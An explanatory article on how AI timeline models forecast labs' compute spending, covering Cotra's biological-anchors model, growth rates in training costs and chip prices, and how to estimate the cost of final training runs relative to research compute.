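# Forecasting AI lab spending on compute for timelines of transformative AI

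## What a spending forecast does in an AI timeline model

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach some stated level of ability. One family of timeline models is based on computing power, or compute. The forecaster estimates how much compute it would take to train a very capable AI system and how much a developer could afford in each coming year, then looks for the first year in which the developer could buy enough. Because the amount a developer can afford depends on its budget, every model in this family includes a forecast of how fast AI companies will increase their spending on compute.

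The usual target is transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra built the best-known model of this kind while working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles in about two and a half years instead of 25. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* uses a narrower definition, AI that can do essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology.

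Neither definition specifies what kind of program would do this. Cotra left that open to avoid arguments about whether the AI must be a single program or whether it can have feelings. But nobody can estimate the cost of an unspecified program, so for the calculation she used a single trained model, general enough that many copies working across the economy would bring the change about. She forecast when somebody could afford to train that model.

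### Training, FLOP and effective compute

Modern AI models acquire their abilities through training. The model makes a guess about an example, and a program compares the guess with the right answer and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. This repeats millions or billions of times. A training run is one complete process of this kind. The final training run is the one that produces a released model, and it excludes the experiments and failed runs before it. Karnofsky explains that each try is more expensive when the model is bigger, because it needs more calculation, and when the task takes longer to attempt.

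Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two numbers. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model and the most advanced of its day, took about 10^23 FLOP, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOM). One OOM is a factor of ten, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP is three OOM larger than GPT-3's.

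Raw FLOP are a poor way to compare training runs from different years, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed for the same capability, through better algorithms or data. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying physical compute by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. If algorithms have become ten times more efficient since 2020, a run of 10^26 FLOP amounts to 10^27 effective FLOP in 2020 terms.

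The training requirement is the effective compute that a forecaster assumes is enough for transformative AI. It must have the same reference year as the algorithmic gain. Cotra's requirement is for the algorithms of 2020, while the one in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* (2023) is for the algorithms of 2023. A forecaster who combined one model's requirement with the other's algorithmic gain would count three years of algorithmic progress twice or leave them out.

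### The biological anchors report

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, split the problem into two questions: how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and when somebody could afford that much compute.

Nobody had trained such a model, so for the first half Cotra made several comparisons, called anchors, with the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. The lowest anchor counts the computation a brain performs while a child grows up. At around 10^15 FLOP per second for some 30 years, this comes to 10^24 FLOP, only about ten times GPT-3's training run. The highest counts the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons, around 10^41 FLOP. Cotra gave most weight to the anchors in between, which assume a neural network somewhat larger than the brain and extrapolate from existing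 models to the data it would need. Their medians range from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, mainly because it is unknown how long the model would have to work at a task before getting any feedback.

Cotra adjusted the anchors, raising the childhood figure by several orders of magnitude, then weighted them and combined them into a single probability distribution. She told Filan that the distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

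The second half includes the spending forecast. Epoch AI, in a 2022 summary of the report, calls it the relatively straightforward half because there are trends to extrapolate. These are algorithmic progress, price-performance (how much compute a dollar buys), and willingness to spend, which is the most that a developer would and could pay for the compute of one training run in a given year. Together the two halves gave a median date of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

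Timeline models rely heavily on compute partly because it has a unit of measurement, unlike "algorithms" and "data". Epoch AI also gives a historical reason, which is that researchers had proposed many of the methods behind modern AI decades earlier, but the methods became competitive only once there was enough compute to run them. Still, the date when a training run becomes affordable is only a proxy for the date when transformative AI arrives. Cotra told Filan that transformative AI could arrive later if suitable training data and environments lag behind compute, or earlier if a collection of cheaper, specialised models changes the economy before any single model could. She thought these errors were considerable, but smaller than the uncertainty about how much compute is required.

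Cotra wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines* that most of her effort had gone into the model's structure and that the particular estimates were very much in flux. In February 2026, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, but that the method had held up. He attributed most of the error to a single input, the rate of algorithmic progress. The model's arithmetic explains how one wrong rate could cause so much of the error.

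### Adding up the growth rates

The affordable side of the comparison is a product:

affordable effective compute = dollars spent on the largest run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain

Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year in which this product exceeds the training requirement. Epoch AI uses a condition of the same form and handles uncertainty by running many simulations. Each one draws a value for every input from a range and runs the model to 2100. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of simulations in which the product has exceeded the requirement by that year.

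Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If spending grows tenfold and FLOP per dollar also grows tenfold, affordable compute grows a hundredfold, which is one OOM plus one OOM. Growth rates in OOM a year therefore add, and as long as they stay constant the waiting time is a simple division:

years to arrival = gap in OOM ÷ (spending growth + price-performance growth + algorithmic growth, each in OOM a year)

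The gap is the number of orders of magnitude (OOM) between the training requirement and the effective compute of today's largest run. If that run used 10^23 FLOP and the requirement is 10^33 FLOP, for example, the gap is 10 OOM.

According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra projected that after 2025 spending would double every two years, compute prices would halve every two and a half years, and algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years. These rates equal 0.15, 0.12 and 0.10 to 0.15 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or about 0.4 combined. At that rate, a gap of 10 OOM takes 25 years to close.

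Recent measurements are much higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year (0.54 OOM) and the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys grows 1.49-fold (0.17 OOM). Together these imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measures directly. The match is rough because the chip figure covers only the years since 2023, while the compute figure goes back to 2020. For algorithms, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for large language models, all of which have the compute needed for a given result halving every six to eight months, or 0.45 to 0.6 OOM a year. Growth in spending, chip performance per dollar and algorithmic efficiency now adds up to about 1.2 OOM a year, and at that rate the same 10 OOM take a little over eight years.

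The summed rate also determines how much uncertainty about the training requirement adds to uncertainty about the date. At 0.4 OOM a year, a forecaster who is wrong about the requirement by a factor of ten is wrong about the date by two and a half years. At 1.2 OOM a year, the same mistake makes the date wrong by ten months. Cotra's spread of 22 OOM would take 55 years of constant growth to cover at the slower rate and about 18 at the faster one, so faster growth narrows the range of dates as well as bringing them forward.

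Writers express growth as a yearly factor, in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, or as a doubling time, and switching between the three often causes confusion. The rate in OOM per year is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly factor. The doubling time in months is about 3.6 divided by that rate.

| Growth per year | OOM a year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41× | 0.15 | 24 months | about 32× |
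| 2.4× | 0.38 | 9.5 months | about 6,300× |
| 3.5× | 0.54 | 6.6 months | about 280,000× |

The first row is the rate Cotra assumed for spending growth after 2025, and the third is the current growth rate of training costs in Epoch AI's data. If the other two factors add a fixed 0.65 OOM a year (0.17 from cheaper chips and 0.48 from algorithms improving threefold a year), a gap of 10 OOM closes in 12.5 years with the first row, 9.7 with the second and 8.4 with the third.

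### How spending differs from prices and algorithms

The three rates count equally in the sum, but they have different causes. Cheaper compute depends on new generations of chips, and better algorithms depend on someone discovering them. Spending depends on managers' decisions, so a company with enough money and a supplier with chips to sell can multiply its training budget within a year. Spending can therefore grow much faster than the other two for a time, and its growth rate can also change abruptly.

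The undated slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* estimates that effective compute in the largest runs grew by about 1 OOM a year over the preceding decade, with 0.5 coming from higher spending, 0.4 from algorithms and 0.1 from cheaper compute. For the period between AI that can automate 20% of the economy's tasks and AI that can automate all of them, it projects growth of 1.3 OOM a year, because AI would by then be speeding up research. Of this, 0.3 would come from spending, 0.2 from cheaper compute and 0.8 from algorithms. At that rate, a gap of 3.5 OOM would take roughly three years to close. Spending could grow faster than forecast if companies or governments recognised the economic and strategic stakes, or slower if budgets or the world's supply of AI chips ran short.

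World output sets an outer limit on spending. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion and the cost grows 3.5 times a year. In a little over nine years, a single run would cost more than the whole world's output in 2023, which Epoch AI puts at $117 trillion. Epoch AI's model therefore caps spending at a share of world output. Cotra based her forecast of budget growth up to about 2040 on the cash and borrowing power of large companies. She set the ceiling at 1% of the GDP of the largest country, based on a comparison with past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Once spending reaches such a ceiling, it can grow only as fast as the economy. Epoch AI's central figure for world economic growth is 1.9% a year, which would add less than 0.01 OOM a year to spending.

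Cotra also set limits on the other two factors, but those are guesses about how far engineering can go. The limit on spending exists because the money has to come out of somebody's income, though its level is open to dispute. Karnofsky notes that labs could become able to spend $1 trillion or more on training large models as the economy grows and AI plays a growing part in it.

If spending has a ceiling, growth above a certain rate no longer brings the date forward. With an illustrative ceiling of $1 trillion and a starting point of $1 billion, spending can contribute at most 3 OOM. It reaches the ceiling in five and a half years if it grows 3.5 times a year, and in about eight if it grows 2.4 times a year. If the gap is 10 OOM, the other 7 must come from chips and algorithms at 0.65 OOM a year, which takes 10.8 years in both cases. The two faster rows of the table, which are more than a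 year apart without a ceiling, therefore give the same date. The slowest row still gives 12.5 years, because at 1.41 times a year spending has not reached the ceiling by then.

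## Choosing which budget to forecast

Writers use "AI spending" to mean at least five different quantities. Recent figures range from $500 million for one training run to nearly $700 billion for the largest cloud companies' investment in 2026. A forecaster therefore has to decide which quantity belongs in the timeline model before measuring its growth.

### Five quantities called AI spending

The amortised cost of the final training run is the share of the hardware's purchase price that the run uses up, plus energy. Suppose a cluster of AI chips costs $4 billion and lasts four years. A three-month run takes up a sixteenth of the cluster's working life, so it costs $250 million plus electricity. Epoch AI uses this method to estimate training costs of $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and $500 million for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). Models like Cotra's need this quantity because their training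 requirement is the compute for one run. Hadshar explains in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Cotra's spending input includes runs whose models the developer never releases.

The cluster's purchase price is the full $4 billion in this example. Somebody has to raise that money before the run starts, so a forecaster needs the purchase price to judge whether companies can finance the next generation of data centres. The buyer is often a different company from the lab. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Adding Microsoft's chip purchases to OpenAI's rent therefore counts the same chips twice.

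Research compute is all the compute a lab uses to develop models: final training runs, experiments, failed runs and the generation of synthetic data (training examples that a model writes). Epoch AI estimates, based on press reports, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on it in 2025. A forecasting model in which AI speeds up its own development needs research compute as an input, because labs find better algorithms largely by running experiments.

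A lab's total compute bill also includes inference, which here means running finished models for customers. Epoch AI estimates that inference cost Anthropic another $2.7 billion in 2025, for a total of $6.8 billion. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the bill grew to $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it reached nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone. A forecaster needs the total bill to check whether a company's revenue and investors can support its plans. The total also helps in estimating how many copies of a finished model a lab could run.

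The total can leave out some of the computing done with a lab's models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own products, and OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue from them. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, it has received none, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

Capital expenditure is the money that companies spend on building data centres and buying chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts this at nearly $700 billion for the largest cloud companies and notes that some of it pays for data centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Companies also record this spending when they pay, which can be long before they use the chips for training. Capital expenditure is useful for estimating how much compute the world will have, and so whether there will be enough chips for the largest training run. It is a poor measure of any lab's budget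 because, according to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

### The final run's share of research compute

Labs rarely publish what a single run costs, so forecasters more often have a figure for research compute and have to estimate how much of it went to the final run.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Journalists had reported compute costs from documents OpenAI showed investors: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed "multiple years" meant two, which makes the full research expense $2 billion. Adding the $3 billion for training gives a total of $5 billion for research compute, including training.

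Epoch AI then estimated the final runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, allowing for the delay between training and release. Because OpenAI rented its chips, Epoch AI priced the runs at cloud rental rates instead of amortising hardware. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For most of the other models, it estimated the FLOP and converted them into dollars. Together, the final runs cost about $0.5 billion, or roughly 10% of research compute spending.

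That percentage is rough. GPT-4.5 alone accounts for most of the total, at about $0.4 billion using the middle of its ranges. Using the low end of all three ranges would put GPT-4.5 at 3% of research compute, and using the high end would put it at 24%, though all three inputs are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. The $5 billion is also uncertain, because the documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the end of the year. If "multiple years" meant three, research compute would be $6 billion and the share would be 8%.

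Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, made a wider comparison possible when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, matched each company's reported spending with the models it released about a quarter later. They converted the FLOP of each final run into dollars with the formula

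cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s of the chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The chip, Nvidia's H800, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. For example, at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. Denain and Wu did not know the actual utilisation or prices, so they drew both from ranges 50,000 times and reported the spread of results. Their central estimates are below, with OpenAI's for comparison.

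| Company and period of spending | Research compute | Share of final runs | Research compute ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai, H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

The final runs' share of MiniMax's research compute spending depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, which is a lower bound because the research budget still includes the experiments behind them. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its disclosed figure covers compute bought from other companies but leaves out hardware it owns, so its total research compute may be higher.

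All three percentages are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle between experiments and while researchers find bugs. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of a lab's FLOP than of its spending.

It is also unclear how far the Chinese figures apply to a frontier lab. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai does not fit, since its share was close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to show whether Denain and Wu are right, and only OpenAI was at the frontier, where the largest runs take place.

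### Cotra's ratio of project to run

Cotra had to make the same conversion without any of this data. She assumed that a whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for its final training run. According to Hadshar, Cotra estimated that by 2040 an AI company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model. After allowing for the project's other costs, she put the final run at $100 billion.

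Of the measured ratios, 4.4 and 8.1 fall within Cotra's range and 10.4 is just above it, but they are not quite the same quantity as hers. Her project includes costs other than compute, such as salaries, and adding these to the measured ratios would raise them. But a lab's yearly research budget pays for several models and for research that may only be useful years later, while her project aims to produce one model. A company that put all its resources into a single transformative model might well devote a larger share of its compute to the final run than OpenAI did in 2024, which would lower its ratio.

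The exact ratio has a fairly modest effect on timelines. A ratio of 10 leaves a fifth as much for the final run as a ratio of 2, a difference of 0.7 OOM. If affordable effective compute grows at 0.4 OOM a year, as in Cotra's projection, this difference moves the date by a year and nine months. At the recent rate of about 1.2 OOM a year, it moves the date by seven months. These figures assume that the ratio stays the same. If it changes from year to year, it also affects the growth rate, and the error from assuming a constant ratio builds up over time.

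### When the share changes

Suppose a lab's research compute grows fourfold a year for three years, to 64 times its starting level, while the final run's share of it falls from 30% to 10%. Compute for the final run then grows by a factor of 64 ÷ 3, or about 21, which is about 2.8-fold a year. A forecaster who used the growth rate of research compute for the final run would enter 0.60 OOM a year into the model instead of the correct 0.44.

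If the final run's share of research compute kept falling at the same pace, using the higher rate of fourfold a year for another five years would overstate the size of the final run about sixfold. But by then the share would be below 2%. It has to level off at some point, and from then on the final run grows as fast as research compute. So even with perfect data on past runs, 2.8-fold a year could be too low. A forecaster has to project the share as well as the budget, and explain why the share should keep falling, hold steady or recover.

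Total compute spending can also grow at a different rate from research compute spending. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. About half of OpenAI's compute that year, or some $8 billion, went to research. In 2024, research accounted for $5 billion of $6.8 billion. On these rough figures, total compute spending grew 2.5-fold between the two years, while research compute spending grew only 1.7-fold. Anthropic's spending has not followed the same pattern. Research accounted for about 60% of its compute spending in 2025, and Downing reports that serving customers accounted for less than a third in the first half of 2026. A correction based on one lab could therefore be wrong for another.

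OpenAI's final runs have also shrunk while its research budget grew. According to Epoch AI, each whole-number generation of GPT before GPT-5 used around 100 times more training compute than the one before, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had more compute available relative to the size of its runs and could make a later run much larger. Someone who tracked only final runs might instead have concluded that OpenAI was running out of money for compute.

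### Counting run length twice

A training run can use more compute because the developer buys more chips or because it runs the same chips for longer. Some forecasters treat these as separate sources of growth and multiply them. This is correct if the budget is the purchase price of the cluster, and wrong if it is the amortised cost of the run. Leaving energy aside, the reason is visible in the formulas:

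training compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × run length

amortised cost = number of chips × price per chip × run length ÷ working life of a chip

Run length appears in both. Dividing the first formula by the second gives the compute that a dollar buys, and run length cancels out.

In the example of the $4 billion cluster, a three-month run costs $250 million. A six-month run on the same cluster costs $500 million and performs twice as many operations, so the doubled cost already accounts for all the extra compute. A forecaster who doubles the estimate again for run length gets a fourfold increase and overstates compute by 0.3 OOM. Rental costs also double when the hours double. A forecast based on the purchase price has to include run length separately, because the cluster costs $4 billion whether the run lasts three months or six. Growth from longer runs cannot continue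 indefinitely, because there are practical limits on how long a run can usefully last.

Another mistake is to compare the price of a cluster with the amortised cost of a run. If last year's figure is the $250 million run and this year's is the $4 billion cluster, spending appears to have grown sixteenfold, or 1.2 OOM, even though the hardware is the same. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion according to Epoch AI, Anthropic said it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. This investment is 100 times the cost of Grok 4's training run, but it pays for several years of computing, for experiments and customers as well as training, so it does not imply that a single run will soon cost $50 billion.

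### Whether the final run is still the right target

Two changes in how labs develop models cast doubt on forecasts of the final run. One is the growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and a program adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training. Denain and Wu assume chip utilisation of 15% to 35% for ordinary training. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At the middle of these ranges, a FLOP of reinforcement learning costs two to seven times as much as one of ordinary training.

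This is a reason to convert dollars into FLOP more carefully, but the budget to forecast stays the same. Reinforcement learning helps produce the released model, and Denain and Wu count it in the final run. In 2024, it was probably still a small part of that run. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, which relied on it most, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the model they started from. As reinforcement learning's share grows, the same budget buys fewer FLOP, so a forecaster who uses the old conversion rate will overestimate the size of the run.

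Heavy experimentation raises a more serious objection. If nine tenths of research compute goes to something other than the final run, a company that can afford only the final run cannot develop the model, because it would first have to find out what to train, unless a competitor's work showed it. The first transformative model would then arrive when somebody can pay for the whole project, which by Cotra's ratio costs up to ten times as much as the run.

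It is more consistent to compare the training requirement with spending on the final run, and to check separately that the company could pay for the whole project. The training requirement in Cotra's model is the compute for one run. Comparing it with a budget for all research compute, which is ten times larger, would imply that a company could afford the run when its budget for that run was still ten times too small. It would also count experiments twice, because they mainly produce better algorithms, which Cotra's model already includes as algorithmic gain. Cotra's calculation for 2040 avoids these errors by starting with the project's budget and estimating how much of it would go to the final run.

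This approach becomes less adequate as AI does more of the research. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures how much OpenAI's researchers use AI agents that write code, valued at the prices customers pay. This use is inference done for research, so it belongs in research compute even though a company's accounts might list it elsewhere. If such agents speed up the discovery of better algorithms, the arrival date of transformative AI will depend on research compute as well as on the final training run. To capture this effect, a model has to let research compute raise the rate of algorithmic progress instead of fixing that rate, and it therefore needs separate forecasts for the two budgets.

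Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate their compute, and provides a first snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Regular figures from several labs would let forecasters measure how the share of research compute changes from year to year. The figures would be even more useful if they listed the largest training run separately, because that is the quantity in Cotra's model.

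## Measuring how fast training budgets have grown

Researchers measure how fast training budgets have grown by estimating the cost of many training runs from the hardware used and fitting a growth rate to the estimates. Published growth rates for the largest runs range from about 1.6-fold to 3.5-fold a year. Over ten years, budgets that started equal and grew at those two rates would differ by a factor of more than 2,000. The published rates differ mostly because researchers chose different models and start dates, and less because they priced the hardware differently.

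### Estimating the cost of a single run

Most estimates start with chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one ran. If the developer does not publish them, a researcher can work them out from the training FLOP, as Denain and Wu did. Researchers then price the chip-hours in one of several ways.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, amortised the purchase price of the chips, servers and network. They assumed that hardware loses value because newer chips offer more performance per dollar, at a rate of 0.14 OOM a year. A cluster that cost $100 million is then worth about $72 million a year later. The hardware cost of a run is the value that the cluster loses while the run lasts:

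hardware cost = value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 converted from base-10 to natural logarithms. Electricity is a separate item:

energy cost = chip-hours × maximum power of a chip × average share of that power in use × data centre overhead × electricity price

A simpler method is to multiply the chip-hours by a cloud company's hourly rental price for a chip. That price already covers energy and maintenance, but it also includes the company's profit.

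The third method needs no chip-hours. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), by Ben Cottier, divides a model's training FLOP by the FLOP that a dollar buys:

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × working life in seconds ÷ price of a chip

Cottier chose this method because estimates of training compute exist for many more models than chip counts do. He assumed 35% utilisation and a working life of two years for every system, and left out energy costs, which he judged minor.

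Epoch AI lists Meta's language model Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, as having used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute at an amortised cost of $50 million. A rough calculation gives a similar cost. If the chips had a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and ran at 35% utilisation, the run would have taken about 30 million chip-hours, or 3,400 chip-years. If each chip, with its share of the servers and network, was worth $40,000 at the start, the hardware would have lost about $44 million in value. In the breakdown by Cottier and colleagues, hardware makes up about 90% of the amortised cost and energy the rest, which brings the total to about $49 million.

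Renting 30 million chip-hours at $2 to $3 each would cost $60 million to $90 million. The rental price is higher because it also covers the owner's other expenses, idle hours, and a profit. Cottier and colleagues found that cost estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average. They expected these to be overestimates, since developers usually own their chips or negotiate private deals.

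The assumed working life of the hardware also makes a large difference. If each $40,000 unit wears out evenly over two years, the same run uses up $68 million of hardware instead of $44 million. An individual cost estimate can therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two, even when the training compute is well documented.

Growth rates are more reliable than the individual estimates, because an error that doubles every estimate leaves the growth rate unchanged. Only an error that changes over time can distort the growth rate, for example if cloud companies' profit margins shrank while the researcher assumed that they stayed the same. Cottier and colleagues measured growth of 2.4-fold a year with amortised prices and 2.5-fold with rental prices, a difference that was not statistically significant.

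These methods cover only the compute for the final run. For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues also estimated that research staff's salaries and company shares made up between 29% and 49% of the total development cost. A forecast of compute spending should exclude staff, so a forecaster who uses a total development cost from a press report as the cost of compute could overstate the budget by nearly a factor of two.

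### Growth estimates from 2018 to 2026

An early measurement, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold growth a year. It counted FLOP rather than dollars. Cheaper chips accounted for part of the growth in compute, so spending must have grown more slowly.

In a 2023 Epoch AI study, Cottier converted training compute into dollars for 124 systems published between June 2009 and July 2022. He fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost against publication date, so its slope is the growth rate in OOM a year. The slope was 0.51 when he used the average price-performance trend for graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common AI chips, and 0.44 when he used the prices of the actual GPUs, which he had for 48 systems. His weighted combination of the two was 0.49 OOM a year,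 or about 3.1-fold annual growth, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.56 OOM.

Costs grew by only 0.2 OOM a year (interval 0.1 to 0.4) between October 2015 and June 2022 for the 25 systems that used unusually large amounts of compute for their time. Cottier took this as evidence that spending on the most expensive runs was growing more slowly than spending on notable systems in general. The slower growth also fitted predictions, including Cotra's, that the recent growth could not last.

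The two trends cannot both continue for long. If they held until 2030, an average notable system would cost $500 million and a large-scale one only $80 million. Cottier noted this problem and attributed much of the slow growth in the large-scale trend to how he had selected the systems. The large-scale sample gave extra weight to outliers. Two of the most extreme, DeepMind's Go-playing programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, came early in the period, and their high cost made later growth look slower.

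Cottier and colleagues used a different selection rule in 2024. From 276 models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023, they kept those that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at release. This left 41 models with enough information to estimate an amortised cost. That cost grew 2.4-fold a year (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9), or 0.38 OOM. The purchase price of the hardware grew at a similar rate, 2.5-fold a year.

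The most recent figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, is growth of 3.5-fold a year. It is hard to evaluate because the page gives it in a single sentence, without a time period, sample or uncertainty interval. Epoch AI's page on training costs still gives 2.4-fold, and the newest model in its table is Grok 4, from July 2025. Readers therefore have no published list of costs from which to reproduce the faster rate.

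| Source and sample | Period | Cost growth per year | OOM a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI 2023, all systems | 2009–2022 | 3.1× | 0.49 | 2.3× to 3.6× |
| Epoch AI 2023, 25 large-scale systems | 2015–2022 | 1.6× | 0.2 | 1.3× to 2.5× |
| Cottier and colleagues, 41 top-ten models | 2016–2023 | 2.4× | 0.38 | 2.0× to 2.9× |
| Cottier and colleagues, rental prices, 36 models | 2016–2023 | 2.5× | 0.40 | 2.1× to 3.1× |
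| Epoch AI 2026 | not given | 3.5× | 0.54 | not given |

The newest figure fits the fivefold yearly growth of training compute after accounting for cheaper chips. Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth is fourfold to sixfold a year. Dividing that interval by the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar implies that costs grew between 2.7-fold and fourfold a year. The older rate of 2.4-fold is below this range.

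The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the chip figure covers only the years since 2023. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a rate from these years may not fit earlier ones. If performance per dollar improved 1.38-fold a year, the slower rate that Cottier and colleagues assumed, fivefold growth in compute would imply 3.6-fold growth in cost instead of 3.4-fold. Epoch AI may also have obtained 3.5 by dividing compute growth by the improvement in performance per dollar, in which case the comparison would not be an independent check.

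### Why the growth rates differ

The change from 2.4-fold to 3.5-fold may reflect a different choice of models rather than an acceleration. In Epoch AI's analysis of training compute up to May 2024, growth rates for roughly the same years differed by almost as much depending on which models the researchers included.

Training compute for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. For frontier models, which Epoch AI defined as the ten largest at any time, it grew 5.3-fold a year over the same period, but growth slowed around 2018. After that, the rate was 4.2-fold a year without the two AlphaGo systems and 3.3-fold with them. Training compute for language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017, because they started small and caught up with the rest of the field. After they caught up, around mid-2020, compute for the largest ones grew fivefold a year.

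Dividing these rates by 1.38 for cheaper chips gives a rough idea of the growth in cost that each implies:

| Frontier models included | Compute growth per year | Implied cost growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten after 2018, with AlphaGo | 3.3× | 2.4× |
| Top ten after 2018, without AlphaGo | 4.2× | 3.0× |
| Top ten language models after mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.6× |

The first row matches the rate that Cottier and colleagues found, and Epoch AI's table of training costs includes both AlphaGo systems. The last row is close to the 3.5-fold rate from 2026. The two published rates could therefore both be right for different sets of models, even if growth did not accelerate. But Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration. For notable models released after February 2022, it measured 4.4-fold growth in compute, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8, which is too wide to tell whether the trend had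 changed.

Whether to include AlphaGo Zero depends on what the forecast is for. Most of its compute went into simulating games to produce training data, and Epoch AI excluded it from its preferred estimate as untypical of modern AI. But DeepMind still chose to pay for that compute. In a forecast of how much a developer would spend on one system, leaving AlphaGo Zero out understates what developers were already willing to pay in 2017. The language model trend is more relevant for forecasting how fast spending grows on the kind of model that labs now build.

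The starting date can matter as much as the selection of models. Epoch AI's table puts the cost of Grok 4 at $500 million. If we draw a line to Grok 4 from a Google image-recognition model that cost $20,000 in July 2017, costs rise 3.5-fold a year. If we start instead from AlphaGo Zero, which cost $600,000 three months later, they rise 2.4-fold a year. Researchers fit trends to more than two points, but even a regression on a few dozen models is sensitive to expensive ones near either end.

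A more sensible comparison is between language models that were the largest of their time. GPT-3 cost about $2 million in May 2020, GPT-4 about $40 million in March 2023 and Grok 4 about $500 million in July 2025. Costs rose about 2.9-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and 3.0-fold a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4. These rates are nearly the same, but they depend on three rounded estimates, and an error of a factor of two in any one of them would change the rates noticeably. They suggest that costs grew somewhat less than 3.5-fold a year, with no sign of a slowdown up to mid-2025.

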